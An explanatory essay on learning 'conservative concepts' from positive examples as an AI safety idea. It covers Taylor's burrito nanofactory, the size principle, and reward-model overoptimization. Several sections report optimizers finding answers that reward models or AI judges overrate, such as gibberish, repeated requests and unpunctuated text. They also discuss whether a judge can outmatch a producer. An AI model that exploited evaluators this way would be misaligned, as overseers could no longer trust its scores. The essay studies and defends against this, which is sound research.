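# Learning a concept from positive examples alone, to keep a system where its training data can be trusted

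## What learning from positive examples means and why it was proposed

Learning from positive examples means working out which cases belong to a category when the only evidence is a collection of its members. Children learn many words in roughly this way. Adults point at dogs and say "dog", but seldom point at a chair to say that it isn't one. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea in computer science to E. Mark Gold's work of 1967. In the mid-2010s a few AI safety researchers took it up because they wanted a capable system to make things for people while staying close to things that people had already found acceptable.

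In this field, a concept is the set of all cases to which a word or judgement applies. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning* (1998), treats a new concept as an unknown subset of all objects, which the learner tries to identify from a few members. Such a concept could be the "healthy levels" of two substances in the blood, which form a region on a chart, or the set of all safe, edible burritos. A positive example is a case that certainly belongs to the concept, and a negative example is one that certainly doesn't. Labelling a case means saying which of the two it is.

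Learning produces a classifier, a rule that takes any case and returns yes or no. It can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets in a case from outside the concept, such as a poisoned burrito. A false rejection keeps out a case from inside it, such as a good burrito with an odd filling. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. In this example, a false rejection makes nobody ill.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, a founding paper of the mathematical study of learning, assumed that positive examples reach the learner at random, with fixed natural probabilities that may take any form. This source of examples is usually called the training distribution. When the examples are good cases from ordinary life, it is the natural distribution, written b. For burritos, b gives most of its probability to ordinary ones with beans and rice and very little to anything strange. Valiant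 required that, with high probability, the learned rule make no false acceptances. The rule could reject a small share of the good cases, as long as those cases seldom come up under b.

An edge case is a case unlike the training examples, on which the classifier and human judgement may disagree. A classifier can be wrong about many edge cases and still work well for years, because they rarely occur. But a system that optimises over the learned concept searches through possible cases for one that the classifier accepts and that scores best on some further measure, such as low price or the classifier's own confidence. The search includes cases that would never occur naturally, so the rarity of edge cases no longer protects against the classifier's errors.

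### A burrito from a nanofactory

Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (2015) illustrates the problem with an imaginary system that controls a nanofactory, a machine that assembles objects atom by atom. The system is trained on files that each record the exact position of every atom in one existing burrito. It has to make burritos that are similar to the recorded ones, but not necessarily identical.

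The records are atom-level because two burritos can look the same in a photograph when only one of them is poisonous, so the concept has to cover burritos themselves, not pictures of them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page about the same problem on the online reference site Arbital.

A commenter under Taylor's post points out that copying one of the files exactly would require nanotechnology, which is the risky part of the undertaking. People would much rather the system stuck to farm and kitchen robots, though an order to avoid nanotechnology is hard to write because nobody can list every inventive thing that should count as nanotechnology. With ordinary tools, the system probably couldn't make an atom-for-atom copy of any recorded burrito. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor,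 Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes the same problem with screwdrivers. Its system has scans of 10,000 screwdrivers but cannot reproduce any of them to the precision of the scan. If its concept of a screwdriver covers only those 10,000 objects, there is no screwdriver it is both able and allowed to make. Yudkowsky wants a concept learned from five burritos to cover a sixth as well.

So the system must be free to make something new, but it is hard to specify which new things are acceptable. Being close to a recorded burrito is not enough if closeness is measured by the positions of atoms. The same commenter suggests that, of all the arrangements of atoms nearer to one particular training burrito than to any other, the vast majority would be toxic and some would contain self-replicating machines. Acceptable burritos are "a really narrow and twisty target" in the space of possible arrangements.

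Asking for anything that the classifier accepts is no better. A classifier that separates burritos from the non-burritos in its training set may rely on only a few features, and an object can have all of them and also contain a lethal toxin. Adding negative examples is of limited help, because whoever picks them has to think of each poison in advance. Taylor and her co-authors give a milder example, in which a system with a loose concept of a screwdriver may produce extremely tiny ones because they are cheap and easy to make.

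Taylor starts with a system that has unlimited computing power and learns b using a variant of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simple ones. If the learned distribution matches the real one, the system can draw a burrito from it at random and print that, instead of searching for the best burrito. The result should be about as safe as a burrito made in the usual way.

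Drawing from b also goes wrong if the nanofactory can print only some arrangements. Stuart Armstrong calls this feasible set f in his restatement of the problem, *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*. If the system keeps drawing from b and discards whatever lies outside f, it may be left with only dangerous arrangements, because Solomonoff induction never gives any arrangement a probability of exactly zero. Suppose burritos containing tiny hostile machines have one chance in a trillion under b, but are the only kind the nanofactory can print. The system will then print one with certainty because of the equipment's limits, even though nobody asked it to maximise anything. Taylor measures the danger in "bits of unnaturalness", which grow with the largest factor by which a system raises the probability of any outcome above its level under b.

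### Taylor's idea

Taylor observes that a set of training data seems to mark out a domain within which people can judge with confidence, and that edge cases lie outside it. She therefore wants a "classifier" (her quotation marks) that uses only positive examples and picks out regions containing no edge cases, rather than the usual kind that sorts cases into two classes.

A yes from a classifier trained only on positive examples means that the case is similar enough to the good examples for people to rely on the judgement they made about those examples. A no means only that the case isn't similar enough, so it could still be good. If the examples are good burritos, the classifier rejects a bicycle, and it might also reject an excellent burrito with a spice that none of the training burritos contained. It doesn't need to tell these two apart, so it can work without full knowledge of what a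 burrito is. That is much of the method's appeal, but the drawback is that the classifier wrongly rejects some good cases.

Taylor offered the scheme as a partial solution, and the word "seems" is an important qualifier because a folder of burrito files doesn't specify a boundary. Someone has to supply a notion of similarity that groups the safe burritos together and excludes the toxic ones. As the commenter's example shows, raw atomic positions do not provide one.

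### How the proposal developed

Taylor's post is dated 28 April 2015 on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky's page was online by 19 March 2016, when Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, replied to it. That summer, Taylor and Yudkowsky published the agenda with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. "Conservative concepts" was one of its eight topics. MIRI (2016) announced in its August newsletter that half of its research team would now work on the agenda.

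The term "conservative concept" comes from these later texts. In Yudkowsky's definition, the boundary around the positive examples should be simple and should let in as few cases as possible. The first requirement excludes the rule "only these five exact molecular configurations", and the second excludes a rule such as "anything made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen", which would admit botulinum toxin.

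Of these versions, only the one in Taylor's 2015 post uses no negative examples. Yudkowsky's system is given five burritos and five non-burritos, and the one in the agenda is given 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. All the versions emphasize positive examples. Yudkowsky hopes to rely partly on positive examples "which happen not to be poisonous", so that the system excludes a danger nobody thought of because no good burrito ever contained it.

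In the agenda, Taylor and colleagues suggest that one might define the conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive, given the training data. They say they do not know whether "conservative" concepts form a natural kind, or what would count as a reasonable one.

### What the learner has to work with

In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant describe the standard setting, where the learner gets both positive and negative examples, as a black box with two buttons. The POS button produces a random case from inside the concept, and the NEG button produces one from outside it. Each button draws from its own fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not know.

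Positive-only learning removes the NEG button, while positive-unlabelled learning replaces it with one that produces unlabelled cases, which may or may not belong to the concept. For example, a hospital might have records of patients with a confirmed disease and many more records of people whom nobody has tested. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Denis, Gilleron and Letouzey, 2005) gives the practical motive that labelled examples are often difficult to collect, while unlabelled data are abundant. Taylor's system has no unlabelled examples, only its burrito files.

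Valiant's 1984 learner received only positive examples, but it could also submit cases of its own and be told whether they belonged to the concept, so it fits none of these settings exactly. Valiant thought a human expert might give the answers in a real system.

A deeper reason than scarcity to do without negative examples is that it can be hard to say what a typical one would be. Hanneke and colleagues quote Valiant's remark, from another early work, that someone who wants to discuss the attributes of elephants may prefer not to discuss "the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". Teapots and thunderstorms are both non-elephants, and there is no natural frequency with which each should appear among the examples. Hanneke and colleagues see the same difficulty in models that generate text, where the training data consist of valid text and there is no standard distribution over invalid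 outputs.

The elephant remark also bears on a shortcut that a reader proposed in the discussion under Yudkowsky's page, which is to train a simple classifier in the ordinary way but penalize false acceptances a hundred times as heavily as false rejections. This makes the classifier more cautious, but measuring its rate of false acceptance requires a supply of bad cases, and a classifier with an excellent rate on one supply of non-burritos may do badly on the non-burritos that a search turns up. Another comment on Arbital makes the related complaint that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid false acceptances, so the proposal has content only if it includes a way to avoid them when the training data are ambiguous in ways that nobody has noticed.

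### Checking a case and producing one

A classifier can be used to check cases or to produce them. In checking, the classifier accepts or rejects a case that comes from somewhere else. In producing, the system has to come up with the case itself.

A classifier that is adequate for checking burritos can be dangerous when used to decide which burritos to make. Nearly all the burritos an inspector sees from ordinary kitchens are fine, and the classifier can falsely accept one only when a bad burrito turns up. A producer chooses from every arrangement it could make. If the classifier is wrong about one arrangement in a billion, the inspector will probably never encounter it, but a producer searching for the cheapest acceptable burrito may choose exactly that one.

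Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky relies on this division of labour between a burrito judge and a burrito producer. He felt hopeless about getting a system to extend the word "burrito" to new cases as people intend it. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a judge would identify as one given enough time, where the judge is a process that people can actually run. In his view, training on the judge's verdicts would by itself push the producer towards clear cases, so separate work on conservative concepts would add little. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build such a judge, because it would have to withstand tampering and catch poisons that its builders had never heard of.

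Christiano thought the main question was how much stronger the judge needs to be than the producer. If a modest advantage is enough, the extra resources are manageable. A judge that inspects one burrito in a hundred can use fifty times as many resources on each inspection as the producer uses on each burrito, and the total rises by only half. He thought a modest advantage was probably enough, but he wasn't certain. He said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

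A very discerning critic can also cause a problem. The 2016 agenda considers training a producer against a critic that tries to tell its products from the real examples, and warns that a system may be far better at spotting differences than at removing them. For example, if the system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the training screwdrivers, a critic that notices the paint will reject every screwdriver the system can make.

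## Why concepts learned from labelled judgements fail at the margins

The case for learning from positive examples begins with an argument that classifiers trained on both good and bad cases go wrong on edge cases, and that an optimising system will find the mistakes. It has five premises:

1. Labels settle what the concept is only in the region that the labelled cases cover.
2. The bad cases in the training data are unlike the bad cases that an optimiser comes across.
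3. Optimisation tends to push a variable to an extreme if the learned concept ignores it.
4. People are unreliable judges of strange cases, so extra labels help less there.
5. Optimisation picks out the cases whose scores are mistakenly high.

Theorems and measurements support the first and last of these claims, but the claim about human judges rests mainly on plausibility, and some evidence goes against it.

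### Where there are no labels

Taylor and colleagues retell a parable from Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) in which the US Army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In the photographs, the Soviet tanks are all in sunshine and the American ones are all under cloud, so the network learns to measure brightness. Both "Soviet tank" and "sunny day" fit every photograph, so only a picture that breaks the pattern, such as a Soviet tank under cloud, could show which rule the network has learned.

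*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector whose training and test images all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass, pass the test and then miss a cow standing on sand. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem.

A system can also learn to handle rare cases badly even when its training data includes them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two self-driving systems that learn by imitating people. One is slightly better at predicting where a person would steer on a wide road, but worse at reacting to rare hazards. Wide roads are so common that this system can get the better average score, although it is far more dangerous.

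### Confidence far from the data

A small example shows what a classifier may do where it has no labels. Suppose that it looks only at weight. The good burritos in its training set weigh between 300 and 500 grams, and the non-burritos, all of them small snacks, weigh between 50 and 150 grams. A logistic classifier computes a score that changes in a straight line with weight, then converts the score into a probability. Suppose that training settles on

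p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 225)/50)),

where x is the weight in grams and p(x) is the classifier's confidence that the object is a burrito.

| Weight | Confidence | Labelled cases at this weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 7.6% | non-burritos |
| 300 g | 81.8% | burritos |
| 400 g | 97.1% | burritos |
| 500 g | 99.6% | burritos |
| 1,000 g | 99.99998% | none |

With a cut-off at 50%, the classifier gets every training case right. But a system that looks for the object the classifier is most confident about will make the heaviest thing it can. Raising the cut-off to 99.9% makes this worse, because the classifier then accepts only objects above about 570 grams. It rejects every burrito in the training set and still accepts anything much heavier.

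A straight-line score cannot represent an upper limit on weight. A more flexible classifier could, but these labels contain no evidence about where the limit should be.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks has the same defect. A ReLU network is a standard type of network whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a straight-line function within each. Almost any input, when multiplied by larger and larger numbers, eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, one class's lead in score over the others keeps growing, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. The proof assumes only that no two classes' scores have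 identical slopes in that region.

The researchers tried this on networks they had trained on four image datasets. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing constant until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median constant ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But when the researchers clipped the multiplied noise to that range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images.

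Other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each training case contributes to the score by an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from the training cases, every contribution is close to zero, so every class has nearly the same score. With two classes, the confidence falls to about 50%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes adding an extra class whose share of the confidence grows with distance until it dominates the original classes.

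These designs handle objects that are far from the data in every sense, such as a burrito weighing a tonne. They help less with a poisoned burrito, which is close to good burritos in nearly every respect.

### Bad examples that nobody collected

Much of the recent evidence about edge cases comes from reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. A reward model learns from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The rejected answers act as the negative examples, but they too normally come from an ordinary language model, so they are usually recognisable attempts at the task.

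An optimiser finds other kinds of bad answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to find answers that a reward model overrated, and applied this method to three of the best reward models then available. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the request, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Four people then compared the overrated answers with ordinary ones, without knowing how each answer had been produced. They disagreed with the three reward models on 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs respectively, with about 50 pairs per model.

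Unfamiliar inputs aren't enough to cause such failures. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave random gibberish low scores, but that optimisation could produce other gibberish that the model scored above good answers. A developer who had tested the model on random gibberish would have been falsely reassured. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind this kind of training, concludes more generally that a reward model has to be reliable in the places that "optimization will actively seek out".

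### Variables that the concept ignores

In support of conservative concepts, Taylor and colleagues quote a 2014 remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He wrote that if a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Taylor and colleagues' tiny screwdriver is an example, because a system whose concept of a screwdriver ignores size is free to shrink it to save metal.

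*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason why an ignored variable would go to an extreme instead of staying where it was: the variables compete for shared resources. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the system's objective includes only some of them. If an omitted attribute is still above its minimum, the system can improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. The system can therefore come to rest only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

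One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and as little as possible of the other two. If that minimum is zero, the total is about 14. In a simulation that started with high diversity and well-being, the total first rose and then fell quickly, so an early check would have shown an improvement.

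The harm depends on how far the neglected attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any fixed amount if the attribute's lower limit is low enough. The proof assumes that people's utility can't stay above a fixed level while any attribute grows or shrinks without limit. Russell is therefore right to say "often". A system may leave a variable unchanged if doing so doesn't hinder its objective, and an extreme value may do little harm.

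This model may not fit learned concepts well. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism by Neth (2026), who found the result insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of imperfect objective. An objective could depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. That seems closer to the usual situation in machine learning, where a classifier takes the size of the screwdriver into account, but does so wrongly at sizes it has never encountered. The paper shows that catastrophic objectives of this kind can exist too.

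### People judging strange cases

Taylor and colleagues doubt that collecting the missing labels at the margins will be enough, partly because people may find weird examples hard to judge.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) helps separate two sources of difficulty. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical or emotional harm. It is vague if it has one meaning with a blurred boundary, like "tall". "Safe burrito" is both, because it could mean safe for most people or safe for somebody with a nut allergy, and under either meaning there's no exact amount of salt at which a burrito stops being safe. People can reduce ambiguity by agreeing on a meaning before they start labelling, but if the word is also vague, borderline cases may still have no right label.

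Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that language models force borderline cases into definite categories, which hides the grey area. A training set that keeps a single yes or no for each case has the same effect. Their argument is conceptual, though, and doesn't show how often annotators disagree about such cases or how much damage the disagreement does.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a simulation of how noisy judgements affect training. The simulation used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and added a known amount of noise to its verdicts. The noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. It was most likely to reverse a verdict when two answers were close in quality, which is also when people disagree most. Smaller reward models trained on the noisy comparisons still improved with more data in roughly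 the same pattern as without the noise, although the pattern fit the results a little less closely.

Asking more judges tends to average out random disagreement, but it doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. For example, if a burrito contains a poison with no taste or smell, every taster will approve it.

The experiment by Bukharin and colleagues suggests that people can judge at least some strange cases. Their annotators had little trouble recognising that an overrated answer was worse than an ordinary one, and rejecting gibberish takes no special training. AI judges were less dependable. For one reward model, people confirmed 83% of the failures while the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, although the researchers counted Llama's verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

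Most of the failures researchers have found so far involve bizarre-looking cases that people would have labelled correctly if shown them. The premise about human judges is much stronger for cases that look ordinary but are not. These cases are dangerous because people misjudge them, which also makes them harder to study, since an experiment that relies on human verdicts will count the failures as successes.

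### How optimisation selects for errors

Cross and colleagues show that a single error in a learned value function can make an optimising system choose the worst option. In their example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. People value the best of the four settings at 0.9, two slower ones at 0.7 and 0.4, and the one that causes a crash at 0. If the learned function is right about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, the system will choose the crash. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and a function with one such error would still make the system choose the crash, even though it agrees with people on over 99.9999% of the settings.

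They prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, and don't value all outcomes equally, then any test that permits even one outcome to be wrong can let a catastrophic value function through. The theorem shows only that such functions exist, and it concerns a system with unlimited power to optimise. We would have to measure how likely training is to produce one and how much optimisation it takes to do harm.

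The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for a good answer, and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against them. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

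One of their two methods of optimisation was simply to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain from optimising grows in proportion to d, but the loss grows in proportion to d². The gold score is therefore highest at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost by d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

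Ordinary measurement error would not produce this fall in quality. Suppose that each learned score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so selecting for higher scores would never lower average quality. Since quality did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or some other mechanism is at work. Errors that grow as the search moves away from the training data would be consistent with the fall.

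AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and an AI judge decided which criteria the model's answer met. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 hard health questions from a separate source. Both the training judge and a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much to run, graded the answers. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

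The stronger judge can also make mistakes, so the size of the gap between the two is hard to interpret. But its score started to fall as the other rose, which would not happen if it were only harsher by a constant amount. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that no single weakness was rewarded every time. On science questions, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The peak scores changed little.

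More labels help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest achievable gain in quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, the 500-fold increase raises the highest achievable gain by about 40%. The exact form is uncertain, because the plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, but growth in proportion to the amount of data, or to its square root, fitted much worse.

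The theoretical explanation for the rule relies on the gaps between labels. It assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparisons give no information about answers they don't include. One can therefore do no better than choose among the answers that have been compared, and the best of a larger random collection is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. Real reward models can generalise from one answer to another, so it is surprising that a model without generalisation describes them so well.

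### Adding the missing examples

Adversarial training is the most direct reply to the argument. If the training data lack the bad cases that an optimiser would find, one can run an optimiser, collect what it finds, label it as bad and train again. In the burrito example, a flexible classifier trained on a two-kilogram object labelled as bad would have to set an upper weight limit somewhere between 500 grams and 2 kilograms.

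Hein and colleagues tried a version of this for images. They searched for noise images that made the network confident and trained it to spread its confidence evenly over the classes on those images. For a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, average confidence on worst-case noise fell from 100% to 11%, close to the minimum of 10%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't suffer. But average confidence on photographs from a related dataset, with different classes of object, stayed at 76%. The method reduced overconfidence on the kind of bad example the researchers supplied, but not on a more natural kind. Larger multiples of the noise could also still make the network overconfident.

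Bukharin and colleagues applied the idea to reward models with more success. They added about 1,000 overrated answers to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. A language model trained with the improved reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before its quality declined.

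The procedure required no new human labels, so it largely avoids the problem of people judging strange cases. The researchers looked for answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low, and assumed these were bad. This comes close to Taylor's idea, because the training treats an answer as unacceptable when it is too unlike the ordinary ones for the models to agree about it. The assumption was reasonable in the cases they checked. Among overrated answers, greater disagreement between the models went with lower quality (a correlation of −0.70), though among ordinary answers there was almost no correlation (−0.05).

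The method misses errors that both reward models share, because their scores then agree on a bad answer and the search passes over it. The procedure also took three times as much computing as ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. In the experiment with a simulated human judge, the language model's best quality improved only slightly.

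If a search for adversarial examples fails after two rounds, that is good evidence that the model can withstand that search, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a different or more powerful one. Taylor and colleagues warned in 2016 that models trained on many correctly labelled adversarial examples tend to have others.

### Concepts that large models already have

A second reply is that labels are not the only source of information about the concept. A network trained on a great deal of human text may have a good idea of what a burrito is, and of what poison does, before anyone labels any cases. The labels then only have to indicate which of its existing concepts people mean. If that concept matches the human one even far from the labelled cases, the gaps between those cases matter much less.

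Some of the evidence is encouraging. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models reached higher gold scores from the same number of labels. The top-ranked model that Zhang and colleagues examined did reject random gibberish. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for three times the optimal time, without deliberately searching for failures, many of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. People confirmed a failure in only about a fifth of the pairs they checked.

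However, larger models are not reliably safer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of one good answer and one designed to exploit a known weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but several did worse than chance on particular kinds of exploit. The largest did worse than several smaller models on most kinds. The reward model that overrated answers without punctuation in the study by Bukharin and colleagues had 340 billion parameters.

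The experiment by Yang and colleagues is a closer test, because their training judge was a general-purpose language model given the criteria in plain English. It didn't have to learn what "well organised" means from a few thousand labels, yet optimisation still produced answers that the judge overrated. The stronger judge detected the decline, which suggests that a better model's understanding of the criteria can extend further and gives some support to Christiano's hope of a judge that outmatches the producer. But the stronger judge was used only to grade the answers, not to train the model that produced them, so its own errors never came under the same pressure.

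## How narrow a concept drawn from positive examples should be

Ordinary training tends to settle on one of the simplest concepts that fit the labelled examples, whereas a conservative concept should also let in as little as possible beyond them. Arbital illustrates the idea with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to an unknown category of numbers, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Yudkowsky considers four concepts that fit all seven answers:

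- "All odd numbers" is the simplest.
- "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is simple and conservative.
- "Primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated, and more conservative still.
- "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is conservative but not simple.

The three negative examples don't help to choose among these concepts, because all four exclude every even number. The choice matters a lot when a system searches for extreme cases. If someone asks for the largest number in the category, a system that has learned "all odd numbers" can answer with 9 to the power of 999. A system that has learned either of the middle two concepts will answer 19, which was one of the examples.

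A concept that includes only the training examples is useless for making anything, because it rejects every new case. A concept of intermediate breadth permits some new cases but wrongly rejects others. Taylor accepts these false rejections in a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017).

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a narrow concept is enough to make a system safe. If a system learns its goal from examples of smiling faces, a simple concept might lead it to make vast numbers of molecule-sized smileys. A conservative concept might restrict it to smiles on the heads of real people who feel pleasure, but the system could still produce those smiles with heroin. He also worries that a strong enough search might find a dangerous case that fits even a simple and narrow concept.

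### The size principle

Probability theory offers one reason to prefer narrow concepts. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, assumes that each example is a random draw from the concept and that every member is equally likely to come up. If a concept h has |h| members, the probability of drawing a particular one is 1/|h|. For n independent examples X, all of them in h, the probability is

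p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ.

If any example lies outside a candidate concept h, the probability of the examples under h is zero. Tenenbaum calls the preference for smaller concepts the size principle. For example, if the category were all odd numbers below 100, it would be a strange coincidence for four random draws all to be primes under 20.

To use the principle, a learner first gives each concept a prior probability for how plausible it is before any examples arrive. It then multiplies each prior by p(X | h) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for the number game, using only numbers below 100 and priors chosen for illustration.

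| Concept | Members | Prior | Probability of the four examples | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 0.50 | 0.00000016 | 0.0005 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.00015 | 0.28 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.00042 | 0.48 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.0039 | 0.24 |

After four examples, the concept that was most probable at first has become almost impossible. To estimate whether a new number belongs, Tenenbaum's learner adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it. It gives 7 a 76% chance of belonging, 9 a 28% chance and 21 a 0.05% chance.

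This reasoning depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose somebody had picked numbers without regard to the category and then looked up which ones belonged. The examples would then all be small primes because of which numbers the person picked, and this would give no reason to prefer a small concept. Every concept that fits would keep its prior, and 21 would have a 50% chance of belonging. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a summary of Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis, points out that more examples of this kind never help to decide between the concepts that still fit.

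The size principle also needs a prior, because without one it always favours the bare list of examples, the smallest concept that fits them. In the table, the list's probability starts at only 1% and still rises to 24%. If four more draws repeated the same four numbers, it would rise to 79%.

Priors are partly a matter of judgement. Murphy gives the example of a learner who sees the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they follow an arithmetical rule, 400 seems likely to belong and 1183 doesn't, but the reverse is true if they are healthy cholesterol levels.

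Murphy also derives what happens when the concept is a range of values, such as the healthy levels of a substance in the blood. Suppose that the n examples span a distance r, that a new case lies a distance d outside them, and that the learner has no prior view about the scale of the range. The probability that the new case belongs is then

1 / (1 + d/r)ⁿ⁻¹.

If the example burritos weigh between 300 and 500 grams, the formula gives a one-kilogram object a 0.7% chance of being a burrito after five examples and about 0.001% after ten. The logistic classifier trained on burritos and snacks gave the same object a probability close to 100%. A 520-gram object has a 68% chance after five examples and 42% after ten, so the boundary tightens gradually.

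With several variables, the learner multiplies the bases, one for each variable, so a variable that barely varies among the examples gets a very tight limit. If none of the good burritos contained botulinum toxin, for instance, the learner would reject any burrito with a trace of it. But it can do this only if it measures toxin, and it treats harmless regularities the same way. If all the training burritos happened to be exactly 15 centimetres long, it would reject a 16-centimetre one.

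Tenenbaum tested his model on eight people, who saw one or more numbers from a category and rated how likely 30 other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing just the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A rival model that always picks the smallest concept that fits the examples accounted for 47%, and Tenenbaum calls it "too conservative" when examples are few.

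That criticism applies to the smallest-concept learner as a description of people, but the learner has an advantage as a policy for a machine that makes food. It starts narrow and widens as it sees more good cases, whereas Tenenbaum's learner starts broad and narrows, so with few examples Tenenbaum's is more likely to let in something bad. People may not follow the size principle very closely anyway. Fernbach (2006) found in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* that people followed it more often when the task made explicit that the examples came from the category, but not consistently.

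### Could five burritos rule out a poison?

The size principle makes it possible to work out when wholesome burritos would teach a system to avoid poison, as Yudkowsky hopes. Choosing the most probable concept is the same as minimising

−log₂ p(h) + n log₂ |h|.

If the prior favours simple concepts, the first term penalises complexity, measured in bits. The second term penalises the concept's size, and this penalty grows with every example.

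Suppose the clause "and contains no botulinum toxin" adds 20 bits of complexity to a concept, which lowers the concept's prior by a factor of about a million. If the clause excludes half of the cases the looser concept covers, each example provides one bit of evidence for the clause, so the learner needs more than 20 burritos to adopt it. If the clause excludes only 1% of the cases, the learner needs about 1,380. For five burritos to be enough, the clause has to exclude about 94% of the cases.

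The learner might well exclude poisonous burritos in the space of atomic arrangements if most arrangements near a real burrito are toxic, as the commenter under Taylor's post suggested. It must also be able to express "not poisonous" fairly briefly. If it can't, more examples of safe burritos won't make it add that condition, though it might still exclude the poison through some other regularity.

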